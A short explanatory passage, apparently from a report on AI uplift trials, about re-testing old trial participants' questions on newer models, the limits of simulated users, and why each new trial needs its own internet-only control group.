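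Researchers can update an old trial cheaply by putting its participants' questions to a new model and checking the answers. This shows whether the new model still makes particular mistakes, but not what the participants would have asked next or whether they would have followed the better advice. Simulated users may not fill that gap, since they were a poor guide to real ones in the British study of medical chatbots.

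The control group's results stay useful for longer. Before 2025, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could complete the laboratory tasks with only the internet. The 6.6% who did so in the trial give later researchers a starting point, but each new trial still needs its own control group because instructional videos improve, search engines add AI summaries, and new volunteers may have more experience with AI than those of 2025.
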